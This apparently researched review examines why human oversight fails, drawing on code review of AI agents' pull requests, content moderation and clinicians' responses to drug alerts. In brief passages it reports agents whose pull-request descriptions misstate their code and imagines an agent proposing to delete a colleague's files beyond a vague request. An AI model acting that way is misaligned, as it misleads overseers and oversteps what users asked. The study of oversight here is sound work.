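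Large changes can cause failures at two stages. More code makes it more likely that a reviewer never properly looks at the defect, and more connections between parts of the code make the defect harder to understand. The changes in the experiments on file order and security were only about 140 to 300 lines long. Fregnan and colleagues expected file order to matter more in larger changes, but they could not test this because they kept the change small so that participants would finish.

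Reviewers can also use the author's description to understand a change, but the description may be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compared 406 agents' pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code with 22,841 others. Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones that they did accept took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 hours. ("Merging" a pull request means adding it to the shared program.)

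This could mean that reviewers noticed the mismatch and lost trust or had to work harder to understand the change. The mismatched requests may also have contained worse code. Projects still merged 115 of them, so a misleading description did not reliably stop a change.

### Defects that reviewers notice but let through

Experiments on code review usually count a defect as found only if the reviewer comments on it. This makes them poor at detecting failures to intervene, because a reviewer who notices a defect but says nothing is recorded the same way as one who never saw it.

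The 2021 security experiment found some evidence of such silence. When Braz and colleagues asked people why they had found the SQL injection flaw only on the second look, three answers mentioned a lack of confidence. These people had seen the flaw the first time but weren't sure it was a problem. If each answer came from a different person, they make up 3 of the 28 people who missed the flaw at first (11%). Even these cases may be failures of interpretation, because the reviewers had not yet decided that the code called for action. People may keep quiet more often at work, where raising a problem can annoy a colleague or delay a release, than in an online experiment.

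Reviewers may also not look for a defect because they think finding it isn't their job. In the 2022 experiment, three people who had received no security instruction said finding the MD5 flaw was not their responsibility. One of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

There is little good evidence on defects that reviewers raise and projects merge anyway. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that projects merged some pull requests from agents despite negative comments, but such comments were often about presentation. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers closed or marked "Won't Fix" 26.2% of the comments from an AI review tool. Some of these comments may have identified real defects, but developers also complained that the tool flagged things that were not mistakes or had nothing to do with the task. Like override rates for clinical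 alerts, the figure therefore doesn't separate real problems that people ignored from comments they were right to dismiss.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Many pull requests from agents receive no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Agents alone reviewed another 7,625. People took part in the recorded review of 5,350, or about 16% of the total. The true share that people reviewed is probably higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

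When people take part in code review, they often direct the agent's work instead of independently evaluating the code, according to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Other measures are less consistent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of those from people, with similar review times. They merged most of both without revision. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from all five agents studied were merged faster on average than those from humans, although requests from four of them received more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies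 have reached opposite conclusions about the size of agents' changes, their acceptance and the effort of reviewing them. Many of these studies use the same dataset but include different agents and projects.

None of these measures counts the defects people missed. For example, OpenAI's Codex had its requests merged fastest and with the fewest comments of the agents compared. Its code may have needed less correction, or reviewers may have examined it less carefully.

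Controlled experiments can show how people respond to code they believe an AI wrote. Khojah and colleagues had 32 software practitioners review four Python files, all written by humans. They labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool, and varied the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was more complex. Their eyes jumped the same distance between points, which the researchers took to mean that they read it no more thoroughly.

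These results suggest that participants were somewhat more cautious, but not necessarily better at detecting defects. Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found the faults seeded in the code.

The extra attention also contrasts with *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), which found that programmers paid less visual attention to code from GitHub Copilot than to code they wrote with a human partner. Attitudes may have changed since then, but the tasks also differed. The earlier participants were writing a program with Copilot, while those in the 2026 experiment only reviewed code.

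Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers who believed a patch was machine-generated looked less at its code and more at its tests. This shift would make silent defects harder to catch.

### When an AI has already commented

Reviewers increasingly start with comments from an AI, which can point out defects but also influence where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this by having 29 experienced developers review programs with seeded problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers reviewed some programs unaided and others with comments from ChatGPT (GPT-4). In a third condition, the researchers prepared comments that pointed out every seeded problem and told participants that they came from an AI. Each condition had 24 reviews.

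| Starting point | Seeded problems found (median) | Different lines commented on, all reviews together |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 50% | 484 |
| ChatGPT's comments | 50% | 371 |
| Comments on every seeded problem | 100% | 407 |

ChatGPT identified 42% of the seeded problems on average. Reviewers kept 89% of the issues it raised but found few of the seeded problems it had missed. They mostly stayed close to the lines it had commented on, whereas people who started without comments looked in more varied places. Reviewers given ChatGPT's comments listed more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Neither set of comments saved time, since reviewers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

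In this experiment, reviewers with ChatGPT's comments found no more defects than reviewers without them. If an AI and a person each found half of the defects independently, together they would find about three quarters. The comments therefore seem to have replaced part of the reviewers' own search.

The perfect comments show that people will report defects when someone points them out. They do not prove that the reviewers understood those defects, because every comment was correct and a reviewer could have earned the same score by agreeing with all of them. Current models may miss fewer serious problems than GPT-4 did, but a person would still have to look beyond the AI's comments to find the ones they miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

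A comment does not always narrow a reviewer's attention. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants saw a review comment about one bug. The comment prompted them to look for a kind of bug they did not usually check for, and did not make them overlook others. The number of comments may explain the difference. ChatGPT's reviews raised about nine issues on average and could easily look complete, which a single comment would not. One developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

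### What changes when the author is an agent

A reviewer can ask a colleague why they wrote a line, and often knows what kinds of mistakes that person makes. This helps the reviewer understand the code, but they can also use it as an excuse not to look. Khojah and colleagues mention that reviewers sometimes approve a change because they trust its author to fix the remaining problems without another check.

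An agent can answer questions too, but the mismatched descriptions show that its account of a change may not fit the code. The reviewer may also be the first person to think through an agent's change, whereas a colleague has normally thought through their own change before submitting it.

The amount of code is harder to deal with. Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Teams that receive more changes than they can read have to examine each one less closely or leave some unread, so even reviewers who would recognise every defect can miss many.

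## At which stage do content moderators go wrong?

Social media companies also have far more posts to check than people can read. Most of the harmful posts that stay online have probably never reached a moderator, which is a failure of availability. When moderators do see a post and get it wrong, they have usually noticed what it contains but misjudged what it means or whether it breaks a rule. Some of these errors are faults in the rule itself.

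Content moderators enforce a platform's rules about what users may post. Typically, software or another user flags a post and it joins a queue. A moderator looks at it for a few seconds, compares it with a written policy, and then removes it, limits how many people see it, or leaves it up. Leaving up a post that breaks the rules is a miss, and taking down a permitted post is a wrongful removal.

Availability depends largely on which posts are selected for the queue, because a moderator can't judge a post that never arrives. At the perception stage, the moderator looks at the post. At the interpretation stage, they work out what it means and compare it with the policy, and at the intervention stage, they get the right action carried out.

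### What appeals can reveal

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a moderation decision, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the decisions users appealed to them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated a rate of 39.1% from large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. His total includes online shops as well as social media, and the rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN.

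These are shares of appealed decisions, and the share of all removals that are reversed can be very different. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it ruled on in the EU. But according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, it restored about 5% of all the videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. The rate of wrongful removals could be higher than 5%, because many people never appeal.

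| Decisions counted | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| Appeals to platforms since the Act took effect | 30% of 165 million |
| Appeals to large platforms, second half of 2025 | 39.1% of 45.3 million |
| Appeals to TikTok in the EU, second half of 2025 | 46.2% of 15.4 million |
| All videos TikTok removed worldwide, last quarter of 2025 | 4.8% of 175 million |
| Removals that an independent body reviewed | 52% of nearly 600 |
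| Decisions to leave a post up that the same body reviewed | 63% of more than 2,100 |

The last two rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. Appeals to a platform mostly reveal wrongful removals, since people whose posts are removed have a reason to complain, while few people look for harmful posts that stayed up. Unusually, 39% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes asked a platform to remove something. Even so, its 63% doesn't measure how often platforms miss harmful posts, because three organisations that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the posts it reviewed and presumably picked clear violations.

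Some rulings against platforms are made by default, without a finding of error. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default in 72% of its decisions because the platform had not sent it the content. Counting those rulings as errors would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard reports that independent bodies together decided 85.5% of disputes against the platform, and default rulings may account for much of that.

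Even a genuine reversal doesn't show which stage failed. In December 2025, a Czech photographer appealed after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The nipples were blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta, and Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the photo for adults only. The appeal would have ended the same way whether a moderator overlooked the blurring, noticed it but didn't know the rule, or meant to restrict the photo to adults but chose the quicker option of removing it. The outcome would also have been the same if software had removed the photo and no moderator had looked at it.

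Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that platforms should have to report precision, the share of the content they act on that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking content they catch. Companies already calculate such measures for internal use, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires "indicators of accuracy" only for automated moderation. Platforms' reports therefore contain no error rate for human moderators.

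### Posts that never reach a moderator

Recall figures give some idea of how many violations automated systems miss. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected these figures from eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook reported a recall of 52%. Taken at face value, this means that nearly half of the violating content could reach a moderator only if a user reported it. TikTok reported 94% and YouTube 0.15%. This wide range suggests that platforms calculated recall differently, and Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the data from all eight.

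*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is an independent audit that doesn't rely on platforms' own figures. It sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than comparable tweets, so Twitter had apparently done little about hate speech in particular. For scams, the difference was 29 points.

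The audit can't show whether moderators saw the surviving tweets, but given the volume, they probably never saw most of them. On average across languages, about three tweets in every 1,000 were hateful. The best software could not reliably separate these from merely offensive ones, but it ranked them highly, placing about half in the top 3.2%. A moderator who read the 32 highest-ranked tweets in every 1,000 would therefore find one or two of the three hateful ones, along with about 30 that were not hateful. Harmful posts would be rare even in a well-sorted queue, and people tend to miss rare targets.

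Tonneau and colleagues simulated this arrangement with the number of moderators that Twitter had reported. The simulated moderators started with tweets that had both a high hate score and many early reactions. Averaged over six languages, they prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets. The simulation deliberately assumed slow, thorough reviews, so real moderators might have reviewed more tweets. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets went almost unmoderated.

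Platforms still give some languages less attention than others. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* cites research that found 16 million users of X (formerly Twitter) in the EU had no moderators for their national language. In Slovakia, the association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. For nearly all of these posts, either automated filters had missed the content or the platform had not assessed it. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platform in 84% of the cases it reviewed.

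The method of choosing posts for human review can also exclude the ones that most need it. A platform might send moderators only the posts its software is unsure about. But *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that software can be most confident about posts on which people disagree, such as satire or slurs that a group has reclaimed. Moderators would then never see those posts.

Many wrongful removals don't involve a moderator. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's EU reporting for the first half of 2026 covers about 104 million removed uploads, 94.1% of them removed without human review.

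### Do moderators overlook what is in front of them?

Moderators work so fast that they seem likely to miss things. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. These moderators had to review around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds without a break, according to *Judgement call* (2025), the University of Queensland's description of the research. Moderators in Colombia and Kenya reported having 7 to 12 seconds per case, according to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*.

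If moderators often overlooked the harmful part of a post, pointing it out should make them more accurate. An experiment in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) can test this. Twenty-five professional moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 short posts, 800 in each of three conditions: the post alone, the post with the policy rule it supposedly broke, or the post with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison.

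The moderators took about 18 seconds per post. Highlighting saved them 1.34 seconds, while the policy rule made no difference to their speed. Neither significantly changed their accuracy, which suggests that the moderators were already noticing the important words.

The experiment was a weak test of accuracy, though. In each condition 90% of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who marked every post as a violation would have scored 90%. Individual moderators scored between 73% and 92% when they saw only the post. Some apparent errors may also have been mistakes in the answer key, which crowd workers produced. But accuracy didn't improve on the harmless posts either.

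*HateBuffer* (2025) describes the reverse approach, hiding some of the hateful content to protect moderators' mental health. One group judged the original comments, while others saw versions that hid the target's identity or paraphrased the offensive language. A fourth group could reveal the original text. Accuracy was 79% with the original comments, 75% with hidden targets, 80% with paraphrases and 79% when participants could reveal the text, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who saw every word still misjudged about a fifth of the comments, so most of those errors were probably misinterpretations.

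Perception may matter more for other material, such as video. A moderator who has 20 seconds for a three-minute video can't watch it all at normal speed. None of these experiments varied the time limit, so the effect of hurrying is uncertain even for short texts.

### What the post means and what the rule forbids

Moderators disagree most often when a rule depends on the author's intent. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them about politics or controversial subjects, where volunteers moderate with the help of bots. In 13.5% of cases, two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions. These disputes were relatively common over trolling and organised invasions of a discussion, while spam and formatting errors made up more of the undisputed cases. Moderators can read a troll's comment as easily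 as a piece of spam, so a failure to notice the content is unlikely to explain the difference.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had been in the role 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But senior moderators might simply have the authority to overrule others, and 51 days is a small difference in experience.

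A moderator can appear to misinterpret a post when the problem is missing context. One practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that even a solid policy can be hard to apply because moderators may not have access to the context they need. For example, if the review tool shows a joking insult between friends without the conversation around it, a moderator who removes it may have understood both the words and the rule correctly. More training in the rules would not prevent this mistake, because the information the moderator needed was unavailable.

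### When the rule has no single answer

Written rules make people's judgements somewhat more consistent. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged whether Arabic Facebook posts broke Facebook's written standards and whether, in their own opinion, the same posts should come down. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.52 under the written standards and 0.37 for personal opinion. The annotators believed that about 12% of the posts they found in violation should stay up. A moderator who left up such a post might have understood the rule and disagreed with it.

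Agreement can be even lower on hard cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people compared two AI models' conflicting decisions about posts on the social network Bluesky. Their agreement on which decision was better had a kappa of only 0.27.

People can disagree about a post because they weigh the same considerations differently. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) discusses a post that sharply divided human judges, which complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and "are destroying everything we built". Some judges may have cared more about protecting the group under attack, and others about protecting political speech. But the post doesn't identify "these people", and the judges couldn't see the conversation it came from. With that information, they might have agreed.

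If such disagreement persists among careful people who have all the context, the standard is at fault. A platform that still marks one answer as correct will blame its moderators for errors they could not have avoided. Suppose competent moderators would split evenly on 20% of posts. A moderator who judged the other 80% perfectly would still be marked wrong on about half of the disputed posts, and would score about 90%. The moderators in the Indian research had to score at least 95%, according to NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet*.

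A platform could separate the two kinds of error by giving disputed posts to several experienced moderators, with the full conversation and plenty of time. If they agree, the original moderator made a mistake or lacked time or context. If they remain divided, the rule needs rewriting. *CoPE* (2025) describes policies written for consistency, with a definition, a list of what counts, a list of exceptions and examples of borderline cases. The policies had to produce very high agreement between people, which may be impossible for highly subjective categories.

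The evidence therefore supports the claim that moderation errors lie mainly in interpretation, but only for short posts that a moderator sees. Even then, an unknown share of the "errors" are reasonable answers to an unclear rule.

### Choosing the quicker action

Moderators who understand a post may still take the wrong action because the right one takes longer. On some platforms in the Indian research, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also picked items they could judge quickly, which left the complicated ones waiting.

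Pay can strengthen this incentive. Altiorem reports that bonuses can make up as much as 70% of moderators' total pay, and employers may withhold them when moderators miss their targets. A moderator who stops to study an ambiguous post or ask a colleague may therefore lose money. The interviews don't show how often this changes a decision, so they don't provide a pass rate for intervention.

A correct decision also has to take effect, and the independent dispute bodies can't bind platforms. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that one body, User Rights, found that TikTok had handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms had done so in about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 20 racist comments posted on Instagram around a football match and found that all broke the rules, but several stayed online.

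### Judging an agent's action against a vague request

People who review an agent's actions often have to apply unclear standards too. If a user asks an agent to "tidy up the shared folder" and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's old drafts, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the request covers the deletion. Closer attention would not resolve their disagreement, but a clearer request might, as it did for the AI permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested.

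Reviewers of agents have an advantage over moderators because they often made the request themselves or can ask the requester what it meant. No individual can settle what counts as hateful for millions of users. But people who give an agent a task may not have thought about the colleague's drafts until the approval prompt appears. They then have to decide what the rule should be, which may be why some people approve overreach even when the prompt describes it plainly.

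Mistakes and delays are easier to recover from in content moderation than in the oversight of AI agents. A harmful post gains readers while it waits for review, but it doesn't change, so a second moderator can judge the same post a week later. The platform can usually restore a post it removed by mistake. An agent, by contrast, may build its next ten steps on an action that the reviewer should have refused, and some of those steps may be impossible to undo.

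Complaints are likely to be as lopsided for agents as they are for moderators. When a reviewer wrongly refuses an action, the task stalls and the user notices, but a wrongly approved file deletion may go unnoticed until someone needs the file. A company that adjusted its approval prompts in response to complaints would mostly hear about needless interruptions, and could remove prompts that had been preventing harm.

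## At which stage do clinicians' responses to computer alerts fail?

Doctors on ward rounds leave most prescribing alerts unread, and those who do read one often misjudge what response it needs. The override rate, the most quoted figure, does not show either problem.

A prescribing alert is a message that appears while a doctor is ordering a drug. The software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of drug risks. An alert appears if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug, the dose is too high, the patient already takes something similar, or two of the patient's drugs interact. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and go ahead.

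With prescribing alerts, software checks a doctor's decision, whereas in agent oversight a person checks an action the machine proposes. Every prescribing alert warns that something may be wrong, but an approval prompt usually doesn't indicate whether the action is harmful. The doctor has also already chosen the drug, so heeding the alert means revising their own decision. They may have good reason not to, since they often know things about the patient that aren't in the software.

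The four stages still apply. An alert must appear when an order is dangerous (availability). The doctor must then read it (perception), understand the risk and weigh it against the drug's benefit (interpretation), and cancel the order, change it or arrange the monitoring that would make it safe (intervention).

### How many overrides are mistakes?

The hospital pharmacist Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the early research in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006). Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts, but about a quarter of those for serious overdoses. Published override rates for drug interaction alerts range from 55% to 98%.

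Many of these overrides are sound. The alert may be based on an outdated medication list, or the patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. Someone has to review the patients' records to find out how many overrides were mistakes.

Karen Nanji and colleagues did this for part of a set of 157,483 alerts from outpatient care. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of the alerts (52.6%), according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* adds that 53% of the overrides were appropriate. The share of all alerts that clinicians wrongly overrode was therefore about

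0.526 × (1 − 0.53) = 0.25

That is roughly 39,000 alerts, less than half of the overrides. But 25% understates the miss rate, because it is a share of all alerts, including those that never warranted a change. The miss rate also depends on how many of the 74,594 alerts that clinicians accepted were correct. If all of them were, clinicians missed 39,000 of about 113,600 warranted alerts, or 34%, and if only half were, the miss rate was 51%.

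*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) compares 23 studies and gives outpatient figures for each type of alert. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
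| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but wrong overrides were about eleven times as common for kidney alerts. A hospital that ranked its problems by override rate would give the two types of alert about the same priority.

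Across the 23 studies, override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For drug interactions, that share ranged from 0% to 95%. Different patients and software explain some of this spread, but the studies may also have measured different things. For Weingart and colleagues' 2003 study, Poly and colleagues list 63.5% of overrides as appropriate. That figure seems to be the share of alerts that were valid, since van der Sijs reports that 36.5% of alerts were false in one study and 39% in another, and one of the two was Weingart's. She also reports that Weingart's reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' decisions to override a valid alert.

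Poly and colleagues found that the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts were "will monitor" and the patient's having tolerated the drug before. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts and chose "Will Monitor as Recommended" for a third of the overrides.

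Reviewers often accept monitoring as a good reason to override an alert, and they agree closely about which overrides are appropriate (kappa between 0.79 and 0.97). But a doctor can pick "will monitor" from a list and never order the test. That would be a failure of intervention, and reviewers will count it as an appropriate override unless they check whether the doctor ordered the test.

### Alerts that never appear

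Some dangerous orders produce no alert. In January 2007, van der Sijs and colleagues tested six Dutch prescribing systems on 29 kinds of situation that called for an alert. The best system produced the alert in 79% of them and the worst in 38%. Two systems had no alerts for drugs that are unsafe for a patient because of an existing illness.

American hospitals' computer systems had a similar gap. In a 2018 test, they scored 98.4% on allergies but 33.2% on drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021).

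In the Dutch test, the systems that detected the most dangers were also the best at staying silent when no alert was needed, and the ranking was the same on both measures. The test covered only six systems, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that hospitals don't always have to choose between missing dangers and flooding their doctors with alerts.

### Do doctors read the alerts?

In *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) followed 14 hospital teams, with 46 doctors, on ward rounds. The teams entered 96 drug orders, 48% of which triggered at least one alert. The doctors read only 17% of the alerts, according to HealthExec's *JAMIA: CDS wields little influence on ward-round med ordering*. If that figure is right, the alerts could have prevented at most about one in six of the errors they flagged.

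An observer can't always tell whether someone has read an alert, and an experienced doctor may recognise one at a glance. But the same study suggests that the doctors who saw the alerts had little reason to read them, because they weren't choosing the drugs. Senior doctors did that, sometimes calling out orders from the bedside, and junior doctors typed them in. The juniors never mentioned an alert to anyone else on the round.

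The stage that failed therefore depends on which doctor was supposed to respond. The junior doctor had the alert on the screen but did not read it, which is a failure of perception. The alert was never available to the senior doctor, who could have changed the order. More careful reading by the juniors would have helped only if they had also been willing to interrupt the senior doctor.

In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three heart wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69% of alerts, and did so more often on ward rounds than at other times. This fits the idea that the situation affects how prescribers respond, as well as the alert itself, though the difference could also arise because they order different drugs on rounds.

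Doctors differ in how carefully they say they read alerts. In *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design of Medication-Related Alerts*, 30 of 33 doctors thought their system produced too many alerts. One wrote, "I always read them." Another scanned them quickly because it was nearly impossible to prescribe without triggering one, and a third disregarded them all and checked prescriptions as if they were still on paper.

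Software can measure how long an alert stays open, which researchers call dwell time. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 100,000 alerts in an American children's hospital, where the median dwell time was 8 seconds. Clinicians closed frequent alerts after 7 seconds and one-off alerts after 11.

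Baysari and colleagues tested whether alert frequency causes this difference by having 127 university students, who had never used such software, enter 60 drug orders for fictional patients. The students believed they were testing how easy the software was to use. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group. Everyone then entered the same 20 further orders, half of which triggered an alert.

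| Share of earlier orders with an alert | Median time on each later alert | Later alerts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

The students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on the later ones but were just as accurate. The time spent on an alert did not predict whether a student handled it correctly. Students may have saved some of that time by knowing where to look in the message, so a short time spent on an alert is weak evidence that someone missed its content.

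The students were much more likely to override an alert wrongly than to cancel an order wrongly. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when they should have overridden the alert than when they should have cancelled the order. In signal detection terms, they were biased against cancelling. Cancelling left their task list incomplete, and nobody told them when an override had been wrong.

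### Eighteen doctors and thirteen alerts

Dwell time can't show how a doctor interpreted an alert. Van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues therefore watched doctors respond to alerts and interviewed them straight afterwards (*Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, 2010). The participants were 18 hospital doctors in specialist training, 12 in internal medicine and 6 in surgery. Each entered 36 orders for six invented patients in a noisy room, while the researchers paged them or reminded them of the time. The doctors thought the study was about how easy the software was to use.

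The orders were designed to trigger 13 alerts, about as many per order as in the doctors' daily work. The researchers could judge 211 of the doctors' responses and found 63 (30%) incorrect. In 51 of these the doctor took the wrong action, and in the other 12 the doctor did the right thing for a wrong reason.

The researchers sorted the errors using Jens Rasmussen's model of three levels of mental control. A skill-based error happens without conscious attention, for example when a doctor dismisses an alert without noticing it. In a rule-based error, the doctor applies a familiar rule that is wrong or doesn't fit the case. In a knowledge-based error, the doctor has no ready rule and makes a mistake in reasoning through the problem.

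Six of the alerts called for a change to the order, such as a lower dose. Those orders are the closest equivalent to an agent's harmful actions. The doctors could override the other seven alerts, although some required monitoring or an extra drug.

| Response | Six alerts that called for a changed order | Seven other alerts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | 90 | 148 |
| Skill-based error | 3 | 5 | 8 |
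| Rule-based error | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Knowledge-based error | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 96 | 115 | 211 |

If skill-based errors count as failures of perception and the others as failures of interpretation, the chain formula for the six alerts is

*C* = 93/96 × 58/93 = 58/96

Clinicians' responses to alerts fail mostly at interpretation, which has a pass rate of 62%, compared with 97% for perception. Perfect perception would have raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 62%, while perfect interpretation would have raised it to 97%. The result is almost the reverse for programmers checking an agent's code, most of whom never produced the evidence they needed. An alert gives clinicians the evidence they need, so less can go wrong at perception.

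One easy case raised the doctors' success rate. An order specified the heart drug digoxin in milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold overdose. All 18 doctors handled it correctly, and 15 corrected the dose before any alert appeared. Without those 15 corrections, the success rate on the six alerts falls to 53%.

The most common error involved captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. If a patient already takes a diuretic, starting captopril at the usual dose can make blood pressure drop severely, so the doctor should begin with a smaller dose. The alert is meant for this case, but it also appears when a patient already on captopril starts a diuretic, where it is irrelevant. Doctors had seen the alert many times and were used to overriding it correctly. In the simulation, the patient was already taking a diuretic and captopril was the new drug, and 15 of the 18 doctors handled the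 alert wrongly. None of these errors was skill-based. Some doctors explained that the two drugs are a standard combination, which is true but did not make the usual starting dose safe.

An alert can also mislead doctors. One patient had been prescribed too much valproic acid, an epilepsy drug, for nerve pain. The alert gave a maximum dose that was too high for that use, and five doctors relied on it. Three of them said they would check the maximum dose later with a specialist or in a textbook.

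Doctors' failures to notice alerts occurred mostly in one badly designed window. The painkiller diclofenac triggered two alerts, and the second replaced the first in the same place on the screen. Three doctors never noticed the second alert. One recalled, "I hit the button and suddenly it was gone."

The count probably understates failures of perception. A doctor who clicked without thinking could invent a reason in the interview, and the researchers chose the more conscious level when in doubt. Doctors also rarely mentioned the recommended response, which was usually near the bottom of the alert. They may have seen the drug names, recalled a rule and stopped reading. If that happened in all 23 rule-based errors on the six alerts, 26 of the 38 failures would be failures of perception.

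Some errors could instead have been failures to intervene. Four times, doctors justified leaving the valproic acid dose alone by saying that specialists had prescribed it and it was not their place to change it. They may have understood the risk but felt they lacked the authority to act. The simulation also could not test whether doctors would carry out their plans. Half of them said they would order a heart tracing after overriding one alert, but van der Sijs and colleagues had found that doctors at the hospital rarely did so in practice.

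Clinicians sometimes took the right action without understanding why it was right. Surgeons and internists took the right action equally often (76%), but surgeons gave wrong or unsuitable reasons for a right action in 13% of cases, compared with 5% for internists. The rules behind those reasons happened to work for these patients but could fail with others.

The participants were volunteers from one hospital, and only a fifth of the doctors invited took part. Those who did probably read more attentively than the teams on ward rounds, so the 97% pass rate for perception may not be typical.

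### Does "alert fatigue" name a stage?

Hospitals and researchers often blame wrong overrides on alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines this as dismissing alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant. Of the 22 systematic reviews it examined, only one gave an explicit criterion for measuring alert fatigue. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which assumes that more alerts always mean more fatigue.

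Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. A hospital can therefore halve its alerts and claim to have reduced fatigue without knowing whether doctors respond any better to those that remain.

The definition includes both a behaviour (dismissing alerts) and its supposed cause. It doesn't identify which stage fails, because too many alerts could make a doctor fail to see one, read only its title, misjudge it, or give up on a tedious response. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), and the doctors described several of these failures.

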